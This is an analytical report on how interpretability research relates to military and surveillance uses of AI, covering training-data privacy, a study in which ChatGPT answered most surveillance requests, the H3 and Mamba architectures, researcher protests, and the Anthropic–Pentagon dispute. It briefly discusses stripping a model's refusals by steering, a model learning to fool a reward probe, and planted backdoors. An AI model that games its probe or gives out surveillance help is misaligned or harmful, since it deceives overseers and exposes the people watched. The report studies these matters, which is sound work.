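In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue that the danger of commercial models lies in the data they are trained on. They criticize AI policy for focusing on the risk that models will help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, which governments propose to reduce by limiting computing power or the release of model weights. Meanwhile, armed forces already use AI for intelligence and targeting, where the valuable input is information about people.

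Commercial models contain a great deal of personal data. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that attackers can recover some of a model's training data by studying its answers, so keeping the weights secret offers limited protection. Methods for making a model "unlearn" a piece of data can even help an attacker reconstruct it. If developers can't reliably remove personal data from a model, a hostile state can use the model to learn about the population whose data it was trained on. They recommend removing personal data from the training material, keeping military systems separate from commercial models, and extending US export limits on bulk personal data to cover models trained on such data.

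A government may need a warrant to demand certain records from a company but be free to buy similar records from a data broker. Khlaaf and colleagues warn that training models on purchased data could let officials automate decisions about people while avoiding the courts.

The evidence for the link to target lists is weaker. The paper's main examples are Lavender and two other Israeli systems, and it acknowledges that none of them is a foundation model (a general-purpose model like those behind ChatGPT). These systems show what can happen when an army picks targets using error-prone predictions from personal data, but not that a commercial model supplied any of that data. An agency that wanted to know where someone lives would usually do better with a data broker's current database than with a model's incomplete and outdated memory.

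In one case in the paper, someone connected a camera in a pair of smart glasses to a commercial face-search service, then passed the web pages it found to a language model, which worked out a stranger's name and job. The face search identified the stranger, so the model needed no memory of that person and only saved the user from reading the pages.

The Reddit experiments suggest that this second route matters more. GPT-4 could work out where a writer lived from local expressions and passing remarks. Removing personal data from its training data, including every home address, would leave most of this ability intact, though it is worth doing for other reasons.

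The paper's argument does not rely on interpretability. Interpretability could become relevant to it if researchers learned to find where a model stores facts about a particular person. A developer could then check whether deleting those facts had worked, and an attacker with the model's weights could look for them in the same place.

### What a public chatbot will explain

Someone who wants to build a surveillance system can also ask a chatbot for advice. In the 2026 case study *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent put 110 requests to the free version of ChatGPT, covering tasks from planning camera networks to profiling individuals and writing monitoring code. It gave substantive guidance on 73 of them (66.4%), including 33 of the 55 (60%) that were in plain language, with no attempt to trick the model.

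It answered 11 of 12 requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, the highest rate of any category, and 8 of 18 about disinformation and censorship, the lowest. It may have answered so many of the surveillance requests because a request for a large camera system can look like routine engineering.

Hussain and Vincent refined the set of requests by trying things out on ChatGPT, so the percentages describe this set and not the public's requests in general. They tested one system, ran each request once in the main comparison, and had a single person judge the answers, although two AI models agreed with that person between 84.5% and 95.5% of the time. They accept that much of the material is probably scattered across other sources, but argue that a chatbot adds something by putting it together and answering follow-up questions. That is plausible, but they did not compare the answers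 with web search results, so it is unclear how much a chatbot adds.

The study mostly shows that police can build monitoring tools without interpretability. A small force can get working code from a free website and is unlikely to train a sparse autoencoder first. But ChatGPT did not usefully answer 40% of plain requests, and an agency with an open-weight model could reduce such refusals with the technique that EdgeRunner used on its military model. This may be interpretability's most practical contribution to surveillance at present, though the agency could also look for a model that refuses less.

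### Showing people what a model assumes about them

The case for the protective uses is stronger, partly because the person being protected often can't get the information by asking. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), which describes a newer way to extract what a model has inferred about its user, cites research by Zhong and colleagues. They found that leading models change their behaviour based on inferences about who the user is, and that their responses rarely disclose this.

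The dashboard made some of these changes visible. When Chen and colleagues set the model's estimate of a user's socioeconomic status to low, its answer changed from offering direct flights to Hawaii to stating that there were none. A participant who did the same while planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day itinerary. Three participants noticed that they received fuller answers after they set the model's estimate of their gender to male.

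They could do this because the dashboard also steers the model, using directions from a second set of probes. In a separate test, the researchers steered the model towards opposite categories, such as high and low status, and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to the kind of user it was meant for. GPT-4 got at least 28 of 30 questions right for every attribute. So the directions affect what the model says, which is better evidence that they matter than a high probe score.

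Auditors can do some of this work without interpretability. *DAIQ* (2025) presents a test in which researchers show a model a neutral question and ask it to describe the person who wrote it. The question contains no clues about the writer, so the model should decline, and any guess exposes a stereotype. Auditors can run this test on a model they can query but not inspect. The test can't show whether the model makes the same guess when nobody asks, but access to the model's activations helps auditors find out.

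Researchers have also begun to trace such guesses to individual neurons. In an example from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a user mentions lifting heavy weights at the gym and asks for the fact box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about themselves. The model has to fill in a gender, and the researchers look for the neurons behind its choice. They call the set-up contrived, because it forces the model to state a belief it would normally leave unstated, and they leave a fuller study for later.

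Similar methods could expose censorship. If a government requires a chatbot to avoid discussing a massacre, a probe might show whether the model learned about the event. If it did, reducing its refusals might get it to answer. A journalist could do this with any open-weight model, but a censor could also use the same methods to find information its engineers had failed to remove.

A dashboard creates its own privacy risk, because the provider has to guess every user's age, gender and income to display them. Seven of the 19 participants worried about privacy, and some of them expected advertisers to get the guesses. If the provider keeps the guesses, the police could demand them as a ready-made profile of each user. The provider could avoid this by deleting the guesses when the conversation ends.

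## Does safety-motivated interpretability work speed up AI in general?

Armed forces can benefit from interpretability research without using its techniques. If understanding a network helps engineers build a better one, everyone who uses the new network benefits, including soldiers and intelligence analysts. Safety researchers call this a capability externality. Many of them worry about it even apart from war, because they want safety work to stay ahead of general AI progress.

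The best-known example is a language-model design called Hungry Hungry Hippos, or H3, which drew on safety research at Anthropic.

### A circuit that copies patterns

Most language models are transformers. Their layers contain attention heads, which let the model copy information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies heads that continue a pattern.

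Suppose a text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Two attention heads in different layers help predict the next word. The first attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" carries a record of "cat". The second, called the induction head, looks for a token whose record matches the latest "cat", finds "sat", and makes it more likely to be predicted next. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in training.

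Olsson and colleagues had a safety reason for studying in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from the text in front of it. This ability makes it harder to predict what a model will do after a long text. The team followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads formed just as the models suddenly got better at using earlier text. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the ability, but the evidence for large models was only correlational.

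*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the causal test to somewhat larger models. With every induction head disabled, the accuracy of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on an artificial sequence task. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but still beat chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

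### What H3 borrowed

Attention is expensive because it compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the comparisons. A state space model instead reads the text in order and keeps a summary of fixed size:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the current input, xᵢ is the updated summary and yᵢ is the output. The model learns the matrices A, B, C and D from data. The computation it needs grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. In 2022, however, such models were worse than transformers at language. This could have been because of the design itself or because companies had spent years tuning transformers.

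In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues gave small models two tests that Olsson's team had linked to in-context learning. In the induction test, a model has to recall which token followed a special mark earlier in the sequence. In the associative recall test, it sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a" again, and has to answer "2".

| Two-layer model | Induction test | Associative recall |
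|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D, a state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that existing state space models lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens from different places. They designed the H3 layer to have both. In its simplest form, it computes

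output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, and ⊙ multiplies numbers in matching positions. In the example above, the shift part holds the previous token. When "2" arrives, the inner multiplication passes it to the diagonal part because "a" came just before it, and the diagonal part stores it. When "a" appears again, the outer multiplication releases the "2". The layer does much the same job as the pair of attention heads, but uses a running memory instead of a search.

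Interpretability therefore gave Fu and colleagues a low-compute test of what a language model needs and a reason to think the test mattered. Other parts of H3 came from elsewhere. Its multiplications come from linear attention, an earlier attempt to reduce the compute transformers use, and the team credits the associative-recall test to a 2016 paper on memory in neural networks. Much of H3's speed comes from FlashConv, a new way to run the calculation on graphics chips.

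### How well H3 worked

Fu and colleagues measured language ability by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. They trained models of several designs, each with about 125 million parameters, on the same text. A transformer scored 20.6.

| Design | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
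| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |

Without attention, H3 beat the older Gated State Spaces design by 3.0 points and nearly matched the transformer. With two attention layers added, both designs beat the transformer, and H3's lead over Gated State Spaces shrank to 0.2 points. Gated State Spaces had barely beaten guessing on the induction test, so the attention layers probably supplied the ability it lacked. Its developers had already combined it with attention, so engineers could have reached almost the same score without H3.

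The version of H3 with two attention layers was the useful one. At 1.3 billion parameters, it generated text 1.5 times as fast as a transformer after a short prompt and 2.4 times as fast after a longer one. H3 without attention averaged 40.4 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 50.8 for a transformer of the same size.

### From H3 to Mamba and Nemotron

Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead developers, later built a more successful design with Albert Gu. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) simplified the H3 layer and used the induction test again, this time to argue that a model must choose what to remember. Earlier state space models processed every token with the same matrices. Mamba adjusts some of them to the current token, so it can keep a name and discard a filler word. Gu and Dao reported that it generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size, and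 that a 3-billion-parameter version matched transformers twice as large.

The chip company NVIDIA now builds open-weight models mostly from Mamba-2 layers, the next version of the Mamba design. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), these layers use a constant amount of memory as they generate text, while attention layers use more with every token. NVIDIA keeps a few attention layers because they pass information accurately between any two points in a text.

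*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model of this kind with 550 billion parameters. The model produced text 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast as three other large open models, at similar accuracy. NVIDIA ran the tests itself and used different software to serve its own model. The models also differ in size and many other ways, so the Mamba layers account for only part of the speedup.

Gains of this size also come from ordinary engineering. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA reports that storing a model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 made it 2.43 times as fast. This is about the same speedup as H3 achieved over a transformer, and it has nothing to do with induction heads. *Mamba-3* (2026), which presents the latest version of the design, attributes its improvements to the theory of state space models.

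### The dispute over the track record

Wache's LessWrong post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* brought H3 to the attention of many safety researchers. Until then, Wache wrote, the worry that interpretability would advance AI had been mostly theoretical. Wache did not think that H3 or its successor Hyena, whose paper also acknowledges interpretability research, would do much to speed up the arrival of powerful AI, or that this type of architecture was likely to become the state of the art. But Wache took the case as evidence that understanding systems better leads to stronger ones, and became less sure that researchers should publish such work.

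Sceptics of the worry challenge people who share it to name one substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency research (another term for interpretability) decisively influenced. One commenter on Wache's post similarly argued that engineers had credited interpretability with advances before, but as far as the commenter knew, none had reached the leading models or lasted as models grew. On this view, clever designs usually lose to simpler ones with more computing power. But the commenter cautioned that because so few advances last, a short record of failures is weak evidence about the next one, which could matter a great deal.

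Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same record, arguing that interpretability had produced just as few lasting improvements in alignment, and that many more papers used it to make models more capable than to make them safer. The commenter added that capability research is easier and employs more people, so capability researchers would probably be the first to exploit any new insight.

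A reply to that comment questioned the last step. One more way to make a model stronger may add little if many already exist, whereas a single workable method could help enormously with a problem nobody knows how to solve. This is the same point as counterfactual uplift, and it seems right in principle, but it assumes that interpretability will provide such a method for alignment, which it has not yet done.

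The Nemotron models weaken the sceptics' case because they show that a design with roots in interpretability can work at 550 billion parameters. They also suggest that Wache's forecast was a little too pessimistic about the architecture. Open models with Mamba layers are competitive with other open models, but outsiders cannot tell whether the strongest closed models use these layers, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish full designs.

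It is much harder to argue that the influence was decisive. Researchers already had the associative-recall test from 2016, and another of Mamba's tests adapts a copying task from the same year. Someone investigating why state space models were bad at language would probably have found the same weakness using these tests. Olsson's paper may have saved researchers some months, and it gave them more confidence that the weakness was worth fixing.

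### Interpretability in training

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly set out to improve models with interpretability. The clearest measured gain comes from *Features as Rewards* (2026), which used a model's own activations to reduce its hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for good answers, which requires a way to score them. A second capable model can check each claim, but that is expensive. The researchers instead used a probe to measure how strongly the model "believed" what it was writing, and rewarded it for text it believed strongly. This reduced hallucinations by 58%, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

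A model trained this way might learn to fool the probe instead of becoming more truthful. That does not seem to have happened here, since the probe picked out good answers about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's. The method also depends on the model's internal beliefs being accurate, as they were for this task but may not be for others.

The result is both a safety improvement and a commercial one. Hospitals and intelligence agencies would both want a model that makes things up less often. The uplift is mostly in cost. A developer with enough money could have paid for the judge, but a hundredfold saving can make training practical where it was not before.

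There is less evidence for other uses in training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports "initial success" with using attention patterns to decide which steps of a model's reasoning to reward, but says it is still a challenge to turn such findings into better training methods systematically. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Huang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) surveys ways to improve models with interpretability, and lists capability and efficiency as goals alongside alignment. Barez and colleagues also cover training-data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to the examples that caused it but doesn't explain how the network computes it. Developers could use it to find and remove bad data.

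NVIDIA's list of key technologies for Nemotron 3 Ultra includes predicting several tokens at once, low-precision arithmetic and learning from specialised teacher models, but not interpretability. Better data was also enough for some large gains. NVIDIA raised a smaller model's score on a multiple-choice version of a factual test from 40% to 50% by adding factual questions to the last part of its training. Companies may use interpretability to debug their models without reporting it, so the public record probably understates its role. Even so, a developer with no interpretability team could make most of the improvements that NVIDIA describes.

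### Measuring the side effects

Some researchers have tried to measure whether safety work raises general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than how capable a model is. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety.

They first gave each chat model a single capability score, based on 12 benchmarks of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense:

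capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

B is a table of standardised results, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. PC₁ is the set of weights for combining each model's results into the single score that captures the most variation between models, about 71%. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

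| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's views | −66.8% |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. The choice of measure could also affect how closely a benchmark tracked capability. For calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one common measure had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and another had only 20.1%.

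This approach provides little evidence about interpretability so far. Ren and colleagues left out transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks. They also tested benchmarks rather than methods. A probe might make a model more truthful without changing its mathematical ability, even though truthfulness and mathematical ability usually improve together from one model to the next.

A more direct test is to measure a model's safety and general ability before and after applying a method. EdgeRunner did something similar when it reduced its military model's refusals and checked the effect on other tasks. The same check on the model in *Features as Rewards* would show whether it had also become better at tasks such as planning or programming.

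However, no before-and-after test would have detected the gain in the H3 case. Olsson and colleagues explained existing transformers without trying to improve them, so the measured side effect would have been zero. The gain came later, when other people read the paper and built something new. Measuring it requires tracing who used an idea and judging what they would have done without it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) makes this judgment part of its definition of useful interpretability, which has to lead to decisions that people "would not have" made otherwise. Researchers could make the same judgment about capability gains as well as safety gains.

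### Why a general gain is a weaker reason to object

Suppose interpretability research made every language model 10% cheaper to run. If armed forces do 1% of the world's language-model computing (an invented figure), they would get about 1% of the savings, and companies, schools and hospitals would get most of the rest. A technique that only improves the recognition of tanks in radar images would mostly benefit armed forces. A researcher who objected to making all models cheaper because it helps armies would also have to object to faster chips and 4-bit number formats, which help armies in the same way.

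General improvements in AI also affect strikes less directly, because someone still has to build the better model into a military system. Rival forces can use the same open models, so a general improvement may give neither side an advantage, though civilians could still suffer if both sides strike more often.

The military's benefit depends on the size of the overall gain as well as its share, so even a small share can be valuable. Models that read long texts with little compute would be useful to an agency with millions of intercepted messages. The US Army Research Laboratory and the Office of Naval Research were among the many funders of H3, so parts of the military evidently thought this kind of general research was worth supporting.

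An objection on these grounds therefore depends on how much interpretability speeds up AI as a whole. For H3, the measured contribution was 3.0 points of perplexity in a design few people would have wanted to use, and 0.2 points in the better design. Someone who thinks rapid AI progress is itself dangerous has a stronger reason to worry about such gains, but that reason would apply even if no army used the models.

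## How have researchers responded to military use of their work?

Some researchers who object to military uses of AI have left the field or protested to their employers. Others have tried to attach conditions to their work, or have joined military projects to try to make them safer. Any of these responses might reduce the talent available to the military or change the terms on which it uses AI. But another organization can also take over the work unchanged, as when Palantir replaced Google in Project Maven.

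### Joseph Redmon leaves computer vision

Joseph Redmon created YOLO ("you only look once"), a family of object detectors, as a graduate student at the University of Washington. Many earlier detectors examined hundreds of regions of an image separately. YOLO predicts the position and class of every object in a single pass through the network, so it is fast enough for live video, including drone video.

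In their 2018 paper on YOLOv3, Redmon and his supervisor, Ali Farhadi, asked what people would do with object detectors and worried about surveillance and killing. They disclosed in a footnote that Google and the US Office of Naval Research funded Redmon. In February 2020, Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped computer vision research because he could no longer ignore its military applications and the threat to privacy.

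Two months later, Alexey Bochkovskiy and two colleagues released YOLOv4. They built on Redmon's free code and reported that the new version was 10% more accurate and 12% faster than his last one. Other developers have released many versions since, so Redmon's departure did not noticeably slow the supply of detectors. He might have invented something better if he had stayed, and his example may have persuaded students to choose other subjects, but nobody has measured either.

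He may also have been right to leave even if his leaving changed nothing. Someone who thinks it is wrong to help build a weapon doesn't have to show that refusing will stop it from being built.

One researcher's exit would probably matter more in interpretability than in computer vision, because interpretability is a much smaller field and has fewer people who could take over. However, it would also harm civilian and safety uses. A researcher who could have helped an army repair its tank detector might also have found a dangerous fault in a hospital's model.

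### Protest at Google

Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work, fourteen months after dropping its pledge on weapons and surveillance. The deal covers any lawful government purpose and does not restrict autonomous weapons or surveillance, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026).

Google employees wrote a letter urging the company to "reject any classified workloads", which they called the only way to guarantee that it would not become associated with serious harm. About 20 directors and vice-presidents signed the letter openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The demand was broader than a ban on weapons, which is understandable because few employees could check what a model was doing on a classified network.

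Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who helped develop steering for language models, tried to negotiate limits instead. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he explains that his campaign began with Google's cloud sales to the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers had killed at least two people in January. He then wrote red lines and oversight rules for government contracts, had experts in military and surveillance law review them, and sent them to Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind. By Turner's account, Hassabis passed them to senior policy staff, who took no action before Google signed the Pentagon deal.

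Turner resigned and published *Why I Left Google DeepMind* in July 2026. He thinks he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant about the deal, but the terms he describes are weak. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and had promised to modify its safety filters when the government asked. If a vendor will loosen its filters on request, the Pentagon has less need for an interpretability technique that reduces refusals.

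In 2018, Hassabis, DeepMind and Google engineer Jeff Dean signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argues that those who signed should explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit. Hassabis has said that Google's principles have not changed, although he co-wrote the 2025 post announcing new ones. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon and had left Google by August. A later note in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) praises him for honouring the pledge but adds that no public information links his departure to the deal.

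More people left over the military contracts. Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported a Google director's departure in June. In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids, resigned over Google's contracts with the US and Israel. She had used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). The BBC spoke to several others who had resigned or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

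In May 2026, DeepMind staff in Britain tried to unionise, and two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked Google to recognise them as the staff's representatives. The workers' demands, according to Gizmodo, include a commitment not to develop weapons or surveillance technology that could violate human rights, and a right for employees to abstain from work they find immoral. Google declined the unions' request but offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*.

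After the talks went badly, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), about 1,000 employees would qualify for membership if the effort succeeded, and the law would require Google to respect the result. But when a British union wins recognition this way, the employer only has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could lose the ballot and still keep all its military contracts.

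The workers' demands would also differ in their effects. A new pledge on weapons, if kept, would change what the Pentagon could do with Google's models. A right to abstain would let employees refuse work they object to on moral grounds, but Google could assign that work to someone else.

By mid-November 2026 the protests had not got the contract cancelled or the pledge restored. Employees had more power in 2018, when Google let its Maven contract run out. Fortune reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have all accepted similar terms, which is likely one reason employees have less power now. In 2018 Google had to worry about losing engineers to competitors that had stayed out of the controversy, but few large competitors have stayed out this time. The known resignations are also few compared with the roughly 1,000 people the unions hope to represent in Britain alone.

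A protest at Microsoft in 2025 had a better result. Employees had protested for months against the company's work for Israel's military, and Microsoft fired several of them. That August, The Guardian and two partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In September, Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some storage and AI services. The reporting was probably decisive, since Microsoft began a review after it appeared, but the employees had kept attention on the issue. The unit reportedly planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud.

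### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic was willing to work with the military but wanted to limit how the military used Claude. In July 2025 contracts, Anthropic and three competitors agreed to build prototypes for purposes including "warfighting" and military intelligence, according to documents that The Intercept obtained. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites a court opinion for these terms and the dates that follow.

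In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the war with Iran began. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in Pentagon systems a supply chain risk. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

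Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon argued that a supplier's restrictions could cause military operations to fail. It can also argue that Congress and the courts, rather than a company's managers, should decide what the armed forces may do.

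The worry about reliability is partly reasonable, because Claude sometimes returned a blank response in EdgeRunner's tests, and an officer cannot depend on a tool that might do that in battle. But Anthropic had written its two bans into a contract that the Pentagon could read in advance, and a ban on autonomous killing gives little reason to expect that Claude will stop sorting intelligence reports.

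This dispute also gives the Pentagon its own reason to want interpretability. If it fears that a commercial model has hidden restrictions, it would want to find them before relying on the model. This is similar to looking for planted backdoors, which so far works poorly on the largest models.

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so two courts heard the case. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, and rejected the company's claim of retaliation.

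The appeal depended on the meaning of a 2018 law that defines supply chain risk with words such as "sabotage" and "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile states and other bad actors. The majority held that Anthropic's actions mattered and its motive did not. Judge Karen Henderson replied in her dissent that this would make a contractor a risk simply for being willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon found unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association, warns that the ruling threatens ordinary licence terms. The association has an interest in saying so, but Henderson's reading of the consequences seems right. If the decision stands, any company that sets conditions could risk the same treatment.

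On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, so the ruling may not stand. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar pro-executive rulings three times since 2018. As of 20 November, the court had not decided.

Meanwhile the Pentagon found other suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that in May it signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The 180 days ran out on 2 September, and about a tenth of the classified work was still on Anthropic's models a week later. So after the refusal, the Pentagon needed at least six months to switch models. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told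 Vincent that the change had "been great", that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT, and that they found xAI's Grok much faster. He has an interest in presenting the change as a success, and the Pentagon has published no comparison of the models' performance.

Anthropic therefore controlled the use of its own model but did not change the Pentagon's terms with anyone else. It may also have weakened the position of the next company that tries to set conditions, because a supplier has little leverage once the customer has several replacements ready.

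The conditions would still have allowed Claude to recommend targets to a person, and the surveillance ban protected only Americans. Rorvig, a science journalist who writes about AI, argues that Anthropic doesn't deserve its reputation as a role model, because it was happy to offer its AI for targeting recommendations without limits on collateral damage.

Still, Anthropic kept both bans at considerable risk. It says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. In a LessWrong comment on *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, one reader pointed out that Anthropic could not know in advance whether Amazon and Google would keep selling it computing power, and that it would soon have had to close if they had stopped. Both kept selling to it. Other companies now have evidence that a large AI developer can refuse the Pentagon and survive, though a smaller one might not.

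OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's business and relied more on technical control. An insider's defence of the contract, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, stresses that OpenAI can run its own safety software and send its engineers to work alongside the military. The writer thinks autonomous weapons are a very bad idea at present but expects that OpenAI's models may eventually help people select targets, after extensive testing.

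Engineers on site could notice misuse that would go undetected with a contract clause alone. Their influence depends on whether the company can refuse the uses they report, and critics argue that OpenAI's contract leaves large loopholes. Interpretability could help such safeguards detect forbidden uses, for example with a probe that flags requests to track protesters, but the company would still need the right to act on the alert.

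### An invitation on LessWrong

Other researchers want more contact with the military. In June 2026 Mike Vaiana of AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, posted DARPA's announcement of the next phase of AI Forge on LessWrong. The post describes the programme as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use. AE Studio had a financial interest in closer ties, since it was already running a government-funded research programme.

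Vaiana's post seems to have drawn no replies, but readers had argued about the same issue a few months earlier. In early 2026 AE Studio invited alignment researchers to apply to its DARPA-funded programme. The company would choose six people with ideas that would otherwise go untested and lend each an engineering team for two weeks. The most promising project could continue for another three months.

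Rorvig objected that such invitations did not belong on an AI safety forum. He compared AE Studio to an oil company recruiting for cleaner drilling at an environmental conference. He considered armed forces the worst possible actors for misuse and thought that making AI obey them would let them build the most dangerous systems possible. He wanted AI to have firm moral principles, such as respect for peace and the law.

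Defenders of the programme replied that this was basic research, in the same budget category as National Science Foundation grants. That fairly describes how far the work is from a finished weapon, but it is little guide to who will benefit, because armed forces have often paid for basic research they expected to use later.

Defenders mainly argued that the Pentagon will build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers help, and that if the researchers stay away, it will build them with fewer and less able people, making the systems less safe. One defender accused Rorvig of putting moral purity ahead of consequences, and dismissed "be good" as a wish that no engineer could implement.

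The argument about consequences is incomplete, however. If a researcher is so easy to replace that refusing makes no difference, then taking part makes little difference either. Defenders of taking part must therefore assume that she is better than her replacement or more careful about safety, which may well be true in a small field such as interpretability. But a better researcher is also more likely to make the military's systems work, so on that assumption her refusal would hinder the Pentagon.

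Whether a researcher should take part depends on whether the military would use her work to find faults in its systems or mainly to win approval for them.

Other readers asked practical questions, such as who would judge the proposals, who would own the code and whether researchers could publish their results. A researcher could reasonably base her decision on the answers. She would be in a much stronger position if she were allowed to publish a failure that embarrassed the sponsor.

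### Should democracies' forces have the safest tools?

These invitations reflect the view that armies in democracies will use AI and should therefore have the most reliable kind. Rosenblatt (2025), in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, connects alignment with the standards that armed forces expect of their equipment. A force cannot safely deploy a model that pursues hidden goals or behaves differently on a new battlefield. On this view, the Pentagon has the money and the motive to solve problems that commercial developers can tolerate.

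There are good arguments for helping armed forces use AI. Soldiers and civilians both suffer when a system mistakes a tractor for a tank, and an army that gave up AI altogether might lose to one that did not. Google's managers argued similarly that democracies should lead in AI when they dropped their pledge. In his essay, Turner accepts that a company can work with Western democracies to compete with China, but denies that it must therefore agree to every demand from Trump.

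The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about what makes a model safe. Both wanted a model that does what its operator wants without stopping unexpectedly, but Anthropic also wanted nobody to use it for tasks beyond its reliability. Interpretability research could help with both aims, but when they conflicted, the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, which wanted more restraint.

The appeal to democracy is also weaker for surveillance than for war, because an elected government can still harm its own population with more accurate surveillance. The argument depends on the danger coming from a foreign rival, but Anthropic's second ban and the start of Turner's campaign both concerned what the US government might do at home.

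### Helping to write the rules

Researchers can also advise the military on regulation instead of supplying it. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers should help regulate AI-powered weapons at every stage, because officials lack the expertise to do it alone. One co-author works at the US Army War College.

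Some researchers propose extra oversight for any military system that meets two criteria. The system must depend on machine learning in a way that creates specific risks, such as misidentifying targets on unfamiliar terrain. It must also contribute to decisions about lethal force with some degree of autonomy, even if it only advises a person. Unlike the definition under discussion at the United Nations, this one would include Project Maven, which they list as an example.

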